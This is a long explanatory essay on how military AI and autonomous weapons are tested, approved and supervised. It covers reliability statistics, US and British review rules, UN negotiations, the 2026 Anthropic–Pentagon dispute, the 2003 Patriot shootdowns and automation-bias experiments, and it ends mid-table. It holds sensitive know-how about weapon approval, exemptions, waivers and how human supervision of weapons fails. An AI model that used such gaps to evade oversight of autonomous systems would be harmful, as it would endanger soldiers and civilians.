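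Language models may change faster than anyone can test them. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt leading models within 30 days of their release. A team that scores 100 answers a day would need all 30 days to complete 2,995 trials for one task, and that number is enough only if no answer is wrong. By then the company might have released the next version. Kane and Chaudhry call the old practice of "test now, deploy forever" obsolete for such models. They also think haste may defeat its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust and work around a model whose failures nobody has mapped. Testing the old and new versions on the same questions shows some of what has changed, but the old version's successes do not count toward the trials the new one needs.

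Testing alone cannot in practice demonstrate the highest levels of reliability, even for equipment that never changes. Aviation authorities aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this at 95% confidence would take three billion hours without such a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for about 340 years. Aviation engineers therefore also analyse the design, tracing how each part can fail and what happens next. This is much harder for a model that learns its logic from training data, because an inspector cannot read its code to find out when it will mistake a tractor for a launcher.

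### Limits on use, staged release and monitoring

Restricting where a system may operate reduces the number of trials it needs. If testers want 230 trials for each combination of five kinds of terrain and four kinds of weather, they need 4,600 trials. If the commander accepts a system that works only over farmland, in clear or cloudy weather, they need 460. Those 460 trials are enough only if someone enforces the limits, for example with a boundary in the software and an order to land when it starts to snow.

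Staged release limits the harm from faults that the tests missed. A fault that occurs once in 100 uses has a 95% chance of appearing within 300 uses. A few units making those 300 uses should expect about three failures, while a whole army that starts at once and uses the system 10,000 times in the first month should expect about 100. The first units bear the risk for everyone else, so the early uses should be ones in which a failure hurts nobody. For example, a classifier can run for weeks beside human analysts who do not see its labels, while testers compare its labels with the analysts' own. However, testers cannot learn from such a trial how the analysts will behave once they rely on the classifier.

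After release, monitoring can show whether the failure rate has changed. Suppose a system is expected to fail in 1% of uses, and the unit agrees to stop using it if five failures occur in any block of 100. Bad luck alone would cause a stop in about one block in 300. But if an update or a change of season raises the true failure rate to 5%, the next block has only a 56% chance of triggering a stop. Monitoring therefore detects changes slowly unless the failure rate rises very sharply. A lower limit would detect them sooner but cause more needless stops.

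It also depends on someone noticing the failures. An officer may learn after a strike that the lorry was harmless, but nobody reports a launcher that the software missed, at least until it fires, so a record of reported errors will contain too few misses. In the example of 10,000 photographs, the classifier misses one launcher per 100,000 objects, so checking a random sample of 1,000 objects that the software dismissed would almost certainly not find one. Analysts have a better chance if they check the objects that scored just below the threshold, although a launcher under a good camouflage net may score far below it.

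## Who decides that a system is reliable enough to field

Testing can show that a weapon works 99 times in 100, but someone still has to decide whether that is reliable enough and accept the harm a failure may cause. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials make that decision for some American autonomous weapons. Procurement officials and commanders make it for most other military AI, and they came under growing pressure during 2026 to decide quickly.

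### A drone goes through American review

Suppose the US Army wants a drone that flies to a point on the map, searches within a kilometre of it for up to 20 minutes and attacks any howitzer it finds without a human approving the attack. DoD Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, requires two approvals for such a drone, one before formal development and one before operational use. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the review before development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the review before use.

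At the first review there is no finished drone to test, so the officials examine its design and the Army's plans. The design has to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and take account of risks to people and objects that are not targets. The Army also needs a preliminary opinion from its lawyers and a plan for realistic tests, including tests against what an enemy might do. For this drone, the human judgement might consist of a captain choosing the place and the 20 minutes, because the requirement doesn't oblige anyone to approve each attack.

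Those two limits matter because the directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Near the front, jamming will often prevent the drone from contacting an operator, so it has to be able to stop by itself. The directive doesn't specify what stopping involves. The drone might fly home, or it might come down in farmland with its explosive still live, endangering anyone who later ploughs there.

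A limit on area also works only if the drone can locate itself accurately. Suppose that without satellite navigation its position error grows by 1% of the distance flown. After 30 kilometres, its actual position may be 300 metres from its estimated one, so it has to turn back at an estimated 700 metres from the chosen point to be sure of staying within 1,000. This cuts the area it can search by about half (0.7² = 0.49).

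By the second review, the officials expect evidence that tests have assessed the drone's reliability under realistic conditions, that trained soldiers can understand its controls and see what state it is in, and that the lawyers have finished their work. They also check that, after release, engineers can reprogram the drone fast enough to correct unintended behaviour and someone will watch for changes in its surroundings, its data and the way soldiers use it.

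The directive requires tests and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts, but it sets no minimum thresholds for risk or reliability. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees work on such thresholds. A single figure would make little sense for both a ship's last defence against a missile and a drone over a village. But without a published figure, the officials who approve a weapon also decide how reliable it needed to be, and outsiders have no published standard for judging the decision.

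### Exemptions, waivers and changed software

Many systems never reach the three officials. These examples apply the directive's categories to invented systems:

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches for howitzers and attacks them alone | Yes | It selects its own targets |
| Missile that homes in on a tank an operator chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| Supervised gun that shoots down drones attacking a staffed base | No | It defends people locally against objects |
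| The same gun, if it may also select people as targets | Yes | The exemption covers only objects |
| Microwave device that disables unoccupied vehicles | No | Its force is non-lethal and non-kinetic |
| Software that proposes a target list to a staff | No | It is not a weapon system |

The platoon's truck-mounted gun is harder to classify. The exemption for local defence covers installations with people in them and vehicles with people on board, and it is unclear whether a trench counts as an installation. The exemption exists because an incoming missile or a swarm of drones leaves no time to ask permission, and because the operator can still step in. But supervised defence against air attack has led to serious mistakes, such as when Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003, so the exemption rests more on the need for speed than on proof that such weapons are safer.

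An exempt weapon still goes through testing and legal review, and the programme has to record why the weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding. The directive does not cover unarmed vehicles, so an unarmed drone boat needs no approval under it, even if the boat can capsize the vessel towing it.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, if one of the four officials who may take part in the review requests it. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing rules, so a drone sent to the front under a waiver should, on paper, still have passed realistic trials.

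An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so "substantially" that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Sending the howitzer drone from farmland to a desert city would probably require a new review, and training it to attack rocket launchers might too. "Substantially" has no definition. A working group of officials can advise on doubtful cases, but only if someone asks it to.

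Weekly software updates might each change the drone's behaviour only slightly, but version 20 could still behave very differently from version 1. The directive's wording compares the changed weapon with the approved one, so the Army should compare version 20 with version 1, not just with version 19.

Smaller changes may still need tests. Engineers describe a system by its operating states, such as "searching", "tracking" and "attacking", and by a table of which state can follow which. Suppose the approved drone had to track an object for five seconds before attacking, and an update lets it go straight from searching to attacking. Although the update adds no new states, under the directive this kind of change may require a new operational test of the whole system.

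### How the software's role sets the amount of checking

For system safety, the directive refers to MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's safety standard from 2012. Engineers using it ask how bad an accident could be and how much control the software has over it. The two answers together give a level from 1 to 5, where 1 demands the most work:

| Control held by the software | Accident could kill | Accident could injure seriously |
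|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nobody can intervene in time | 1 | 1 |
| Semi-autonomous: a safeguard or an operator has time to intervene | 1 | 2 |
| Redundant: something or someone else must complete the command, and independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 |
| Influential: the software informs an operator's decision | 3 | 4 |
| No effect on safety | 5 | 5 |

At level 1, engineers analyse the software's requirements, architecture, detailed design and code, and test its safety in depth. Level 2 omits the analysis of code, and level 3 also omits the analysis of detailed design. Level 4 requires only safety tests. A programme that skips the work for level 1 must record a high risk, which a senior official must accept.

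Adding a supervising operator therefore does not reduce the work required on software that could kill someone, because the first two rows both give level 1. A second, independent device can reduce it. If a mechanical stop kept the gun from pointing at the platoon's own trench, and a person had to release each shot, the software might drop to level 2.

The standard deals with accidents, so engineers would have to count a mistaken air strike as an accident before applying the standard to software that draws up target lists. They would then put the software in the "influential" row at level 3, although a wrong entry on the list can kill as many people as a wrong shot. The lower level makes sense if officers examine each entry. If they accept almost everything within seconds, the software has much more control than software in that row is supposed to have, and engineers who only read the design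 documents will put it in the wrong row.

### British policy and the legal review of weapons

Britain's JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 policy on "dependable" AI, is broader and covers AI across defence, including programs that plan repairs as well as those that guide missiles. It puts into practice five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022, including reliability. Systems should perform as expected within set limits, and their owners should keep checking that they do when a system learns or moves to a new setting. Named senior officers are responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation, and the greater the risk, the more senior the person who must accept it.

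Target-list software, which does not need senior review in the United States, would therefore still need an assessment in the United Kingdom. The drawback is that a small team with a harmless scheduling program also has to do paperwork. Neither country's policy gives a general figure for how often a system may fail.

A separate legal review determines whether international law would prohibit a weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires states to make this determination when they develop or acquire a new weapon. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires a legal review of weapons, including modified ones.

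An unreliable weapon may still pass legal review. If 30 of every 100 howitzer drones crash harmlessly on the way, the Army has wasted money but probably broken no rule. If the drones reach their area but cannot tell howitzers from farm machinery, the legal problem is serious, because international law forbids weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. To tell these cases apart, lawyers need test results broken down by type of failure and by place, because an average success rate of 70% does not show how or where the drones failed.

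Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not set a procedure for weapons reviews or oblige states to publish them. Each state judges its own weapons, so a buyer that depends on a foreign company for test data may have little evidence to judge them by. The duty applies only to states that have joined the protocol, though Human Rights Watch points out in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) that many have. The group objected to a draft at the UN talks on autonomous weapons that described measures including weapons reviews as something states might do "in addition to their legal obligations".

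### Predictability in the UN talks

Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. An earlier draft called on states to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for their use. By January 2026 the draft no longer included that sentence, and Human Rights Watch asked for it to be restored, arguing that human control means little without those qualities. The *CCW Report*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a group that follows the talks, records similar complaints from other participants. One delegation wanted a ban on unpredictable systems.

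The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the negotiators' working draft as of December, prohibited attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons. If a state could not use a weapon lawfully, under the draft it could keep only the smallest number necessary for training and developing countermeasures. But a state could accept these rules and still disagree with other states about how well a commander must be able to foresee what a weapon will do.

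The missing qualities returned to the draft during 2026. An August working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, ICRC (2026), describes the newer version. One paragraph of the draft requires predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Another prohibits using an autonomous weapon when its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. In a UN transcript of the talks, one delegation welcomed the words on predictability because they made the text more legally consistent. It also favoured a reference to realistic simulations, since real combat is unpredictable.

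The earlier sentence concerned a weapon's effects, whereas the later paragraph, in the ICRC's summary, concerns its operation and functioning. The howitzer drone meets a rule about effects more easily than a strict rule about functioning. Nobody can predict which path it will take or which gun it will find first, but if its boundary holds, it will explode inside the circle or not at all. The effects matter most to soldiers nearby, but an investigator who has to explain an error afterwards needs to know how the drone functioned.

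Neither version is binding yet. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Governments did not commit to binding rules. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, and campaigners said most countries supported a new treaty. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The campaigners accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language.

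Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that it might look disappointing. For at least the next two years, each government will still decide for itself, within existing law, how predictable its weapons have to be.

### The American changes of 2026

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 set a 30-day target for adopting new models and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements that do not come from statute. Most of the rules described above for American weapons are the department's own policy, so the board could in principle consider waiving some of them. It cannot release the United States from its obligations under the law of war.

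In April, the military revised its doctrine on targeting, the official account of how commanders choose what to attack. The doctrine describes systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". According to NDTV, it also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson said that the revision followed a process of several years. Doctrine does not approve any weapon, and a fully autonomous system would still need its two reviews, but officers who plan around such systems will expect the reviews to end in approval.

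President Trump signed NSPM-11 on 5 June, according to *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, an assessment by two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations. The order requires the armed forces and intelligence agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. This requirement reaches well beyond Directive 3000.09 because it includes office software and decision support. The White House fact sheet issued with the order, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), puts faster adoption first, to meet "surging demand".

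Under the order, the agencies had 120 days, until about 3 October, to revise their purchasing so that they could bring in the newest models from several suppliers, and to submit standard methods for testing AI. The Secretary of War had 90 days, until about 3 September, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and then had to review it every year. The updated weapons rules were therefore due a month before the test methods they would presumably rely on.

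No text of an updated directive has been found, nor any news report that the department has issued one. One may still exist, since the department revised its targeting doctrine without telling the public. Tan had argued in July that the directive's definitions needed an update rather than an overhaul. Congress may also intervene. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved its own rules that summer. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text remains the best public guide to how the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons.

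The department has sped up approval of the kind of weapon the platoon had on its truck. On 28 September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the equipment. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to give interim approval while the longer paperwork continues. Anyone who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force.

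The department's announcement, reproduced in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, adds that legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system in the same configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the applicant informs the Secretary's office. The memorandum does not change the existing rules for using these defences.

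Reusing an old review saves time and is often justified, because a second team learns little by repeating the same tests under the same conditions. It becomes risky when conditions differ between uses that are described as the same. A gun that passed its tests in an empty desert may next protect a harbour, where gulls, police drones and fishing boats cross its field of fire. The applicant may be the only person who knows that the conditions have changed, but also wants the gun soon.

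### The argument over speed

Two days after signing the memorandum, Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, saying that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". In his speech, reported in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, he pointed to cheap computing and manufacturing, which have put precise weapons within reach of far more armies. The command must be ready for its first operations by 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo that Vincent (2026) obtained and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

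A strong argument for fielding weapons quickly is that people die while a working weapon awaits approval. Suppose a gun would save one soldier a month at a base under drone attack, so that three more months of testing would mean three more deaths. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance the gun has a hidden fault that would kill five people before anyone withdrew it, and that the extra tests would find such a fault 80% of the time. The tests would save 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.4 lives on average, far fewer than the three lost to the delay, so the base should get the gun now.

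The answer changes if the troops already have a reasonable alternative. Suppose an older gun provides most of the protection and the new one would save only one more soldier every ten months. A three-month delay would then mean 0.3 more deaths on average, and the tests are worth the wait. The calculation also has to include everyone the fault might kill. A fault in the base's gun would mostly kill the soldiers it protects, but a fault in software that picks targets in a city may kill families who gain nothing from fielding it sooner. An official who counts only friendly losses will approve that software too soon.

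A second argument for speed is that real use reveals faults that no test would have found. Data from Patriot batteries in operation did expose the system's clock error, but the repair reached Dhahran a day too late. Early use helps only if units record what happens, report it and get the repair in time. An enemy who watches that early use also learns about the faults.

Kane and Chaudhry warn that operators will work around a model they distrust. This is a military argument against haste, because a department that hurries may end up owning software nobody uses. A defender of the January strategy could reply that soldiers also work around a system that is two years out of date, often with untested commercial apps. Both may well be true, which leaves open how much a unit should know about a new model before its first serious use. Thirty days is enough time to learn this for a narrow task, but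 very little for a model that will attempt any task.

The September memorandum also changes officials' incentives. An official who refuses a gun must now explain the refusal in writing, and the published summaries include no matching duty to explain an approval. This will probably lead officials to approve more doubtful cases. Supporters can answer that the old arrangement had the opposite bias. An official might face an inquiry for approving a faulty gun but faced no consequences for delaying a good one by a year, even if soldiers died in the meantime. Requiring a signed reason for both decisions would add a page of paperwork but remove both biases.

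### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026, a developer and the department disagreed openly about who may judge a model's reliability. Anthropic had supplied its language model Claude for military and intelligence work, including on classified networks, but its terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The January strategy told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept such a clause.

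Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement the day before the deadline. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that today's leading models are "not reliable enough" to power them. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He also said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

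Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, replied that the department had no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement, or in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal. He said the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let any company dictate how it makes operational decisions. He also said Anthropic's restrictions could endanger an operation and the troops in it.

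The two sides said almost the same thing about present plans but disagreed about who should decide on reliability if those plans changed. The April doctrine soon made such a change more likely. Each side has part of the knowledge needed to decide. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and has watched it fail on many kinds of task, but it cannot test the model inside a classified weapon. The department can, and its officials have the legal authority to approve the result. Neither side published a testable requirement that specified a function, conditions and a permitted failure rate, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude would have met one.

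Anthropic's position resembles that of an engine maker who refuses to certify an engine for a dive it was not built for, which few people would call interference with command. The comparison works less well after the sale, because an air force can fly the dive anyway and take the blame, whereas a contract that forbids a use could stop an officer in the middle of a war. The department's position is weaker on reliability, since permission for any lawful use does not make a model better at recognising a howitzer.

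On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude a supplier from defence work. Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco suspended the president's order and Hegseth's designation while the case continued, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. Her order did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, and set an early hearing for May. Neither ruling was final, and later decisions may have changed the legal position.

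NSPM-11 addresses the same question without naming Anthropic. Agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend, or disable it or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The first requirement clearly covers remote switches. It is less clear whether a clause in a company's terms also "prevents" use, because a clause doesn't physically stop anyone. If agencies read the order as covering such clauses, a developer could still warn that its model is unfit for an autonomous weapon, but the decision would rest with the three officials who review such weapons under Directive 3000.09, or with the Deputy Secretary, who can waive their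 review.

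## How operators are meant to catch errors, and why they miss them

American rules allow some autonomous weapons to enter service without senior review, partly because an operator can intervene when a shot is about to go wrong. Software that only proposes targets gets a lighter safety analysis because an officer will read the proposals. Both arrangements depend on a person being able to spot an error and act before it causes harm.

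### Five steps in fifteen seconds

Suppose the platoon's gun is back in use and the soldiers now know how it behaves. One night the code transmitter on the platoon's own quadcopter fails, so the gun treats it as hostile. To prevent the shot, the sergeant has to complete five steps:

| Step | Information | Time | Skill | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a possible problem | A display of what the gun is tracking | Attention at the right moment | Staying alert on a quiet night | Freedom from other duties |
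| Understand what the gun is doing | Its mode, its label for the object and the grounds for the label | A few seconds of reading | Knowing how the gun classifies objects | Access to the gun's data |
| Judge whether it is right | Evidence from outside the gun | Long enough for a radio call | Recognising friendly drones | The right to question the pilot |
| Decide whether to stop it | The likely harm from a wrong shot and from a missed drone | A second or two | Weighing the two under pressure | Orders that allow the sergeant to overrule the gun |
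| Intervene | Confirmation that the gun has stopped | Less than the gun needs to fire | Practice with the switch | Control of the switch |

The quadcopter flies at 20 metres a second. The gun's display shows it at 800 metres and the gun fires at 500, which leaves the sergeant 15 seconds to intervene. The sergeant needs three seconds to look at the display, four to read it, six to radio the pilot, one to decide and two to reach the switch, a total of 16. Without the radio call, the sergeant would have five seconds to spare but would not know whose quadcopter it was.

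The first step can fail because nothing looks wrong. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) points out that operators can only sometimes see an AI system's performance getting worse. A classifier trained without images of snow, for example, still draws neat boxes around vehicles in a snowy scene, so its output looks normal even if its accuracy has dropped.

A sergeant who has only the gun's own screen can check what the gun is doing, but without independent evidence has little basis for judging whether it is right. Using several sources helps only if they are not all wrong in the same way. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Ranger platoon leader recalls a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy fighters in one place, and he authorised fire that wounded two Rangers. No AI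 was involved, but Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting it make the decision.

### Approving a shot and stopping one

Operators can supervise the Patriot air-defence system in two ways. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

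Requiring approval looks safer, because the weapon does not fire if the operator is looking elsewhere. The gain in safety depends on the time available. Suppose the software proposes 100 shots, 95 at real threats and 5 at friendly aircraft. Suppose also that an operator who has time to judge a shot recognises half of the wrong ones and never blocks a right one.

| Shots the operator has time to judge | Rule | Wrong shots fired | Real threats not engaged |
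|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Operator must approve | 2.25 | 9.5 |
| 90% | Operator can stop | 2.75 | 0 |
| 30% | Operator must approve | 0.75 | 66.5 |
| 30% | Operator can stop | 4.25 | 0 |

With enough time, the two rules lead to almost the same number of wrong shots, because the operator examines most of the wrong ones but fails to recognise half of those as wrong. When time is short, requiring approval prevents most wrong shots but lets two thirds of the threats through. No crew under missile attack could accept that for long. They would probably start approving shots they had no time to judge, so the approval rule would no longer prevent wrong shots.

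### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries in Kuwait protected ground troops against Iraqi ballistic missiles. They could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Ali Al Salem air base had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British board of inquiry, a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no answer. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired a missile that killed the Tornado's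 pilot and navigator.

The Patriot's computer recognised missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria drew on many kinds of anti-radiation missile worldwide and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's encrypted IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. The aircraft could also have answered an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace.

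Patriot training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew had completed the training, but it had concentrated on generic threats and covered little about Iraqi weapons or how to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But a crew that delays firing at a real missile may not survive. The board found that the crew had followed its rules of engagement and that the rules were not robust enough. It listed eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), the minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

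After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference created a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, the officer who controlled engagements at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director only wanted to prepare, but had either forgotten or never known that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired.

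The missile was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it approaches the target. The seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile. The Register (2004) names the pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White, who was returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* and died instantly.

An operator can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the board judged with hindsight, whereas the crew believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile and followed their training. He had warned the Army in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode, so he is not a neutral witness. But the warning also counts in his favour, and a technical specialist on the Army's own investigation told him that his old paper had predicted everything.

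The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a "substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past about 60 batteries, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If one observation in a million leads to a wrong shot, two million observations will produce two wrong shots on average. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, so nearly a fifth of the engagements were wrong, even if the system correctly identified almost every aircraft it observed.

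The panel found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air-defence systems shared too little information. It also found that largely automatic operation, with operators trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. It recommended giving operators more control.

More human control might not have saved the Tornado, because according to the British account the operators chose to fire at it. The F/A-18, by contrast, was shot down because nobody stopped an automatic shot. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risk of military AI is how people use and over-rely on it, not the technology itself. In 2003 the operators over-relied on the system because the Army had trained them to, and the broad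 criteria and the missing code left them little else to rely on.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a wrong recommendation, as the Tornado's attackers did, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Most of the military evidence concerns wrong recommendations.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify a pictured aircraft as their own side's or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look at it. In most rounds they then received a suggestion and could change their answer. The suggestion came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested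 or still being tested. The researchers randomly chose whether the suggestion was right.

People changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an algorithm, the rate depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The modelled rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn infer that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

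These rates include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure willingness to take advice, not automation bias alone. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking a suggestion.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and looked separately at wrong advice. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, which a careful look at the picture could settle, cadets changed to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Only about half of the easier rounds contained wrong advice. In those that did, the modelled rates were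 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it had not (4.6%), while the young civilians made almost no distinction. The cadets' response is encouraging because an operator should trust a tested system more. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain why the cadets differed from the civilians, but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when far more people had used AI. They were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52%, although the difference in bias remained after the researchers accounted for skill.

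The experiment is weaker evidence of how operators behave during a long watch with a real system. Half of the advice was wrong, and the survey took the typical cadet 12 minutes, so no cadet had received months of correct recommendations before encountering an error. The experiment also could not detect failures to act when no alarm sounded.

These experiments also did not involve language models, which can give fluent reasons for their recommendations and answer questions about them. Probasco and colleagues worry about products sold as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence and sends commands to vehicles. People talk to such a product much as they would to a colleague, so they may ask it to do things that nobody has tested. When an officer questions a recommendation, the model can also produce more arguments without any new evidence. If it misread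 a photograph, all the reasons it gives may depend on that error.

### Rejecting good advice

Operators can also be too suspicious. *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026) recreated the interface and functions of a real military targeting system and tested them on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Its abstract, reproduced on Schneier's security blog (*AI for Military Support*, 2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike might cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

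The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* offers similar evidence. Researchers recorded what people did in realistic simulations and concluded that users may not always take the machine's data into account. But people in a study know they are being watched, and no one dies if they are slow. The same soldiers might check less after 12 hours on shift.

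Kahn and colleagues report that participants rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice. Cadets did not follow correct advice in 44.4% of rounds, and civilians in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust. For cadets, 44.4% is 229 of 516 rounds, but only about half of those rounds can have contained correct advice, so cadets would have had to ignore it almost nine times in ten. More likely, the count includes rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Counting this way would also make both groups look better at resisting wrong advice than they were.

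People can also die when operators reject correct advice, such as a software warning that a building on the target list is now a clinic. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, uses the same case to argue that flaws in how software is bought and developed contribute to military accidents. Both accounts can be true, because a system can have the right information and still present it badly.

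An explanation that makes operators accept more recommendations is an improvement only if it helps them tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of effort to follow can increase misplaced trust among people who know little about AI. A better test of an interface would give operators wrong recommendations with convincing explanations and count how many they rejected.

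### A thousand targets a day

By Kane and Chaudhry's count, the Maven Smart System produced about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 Iran campaign. One person reviewing all of them without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. If ten people were on duty at all times, each target could get about 14 minutes of one person's time.

| Time spent on each target | Work for 1,000 targets | Eight-hour shifts |
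|---|---|---|
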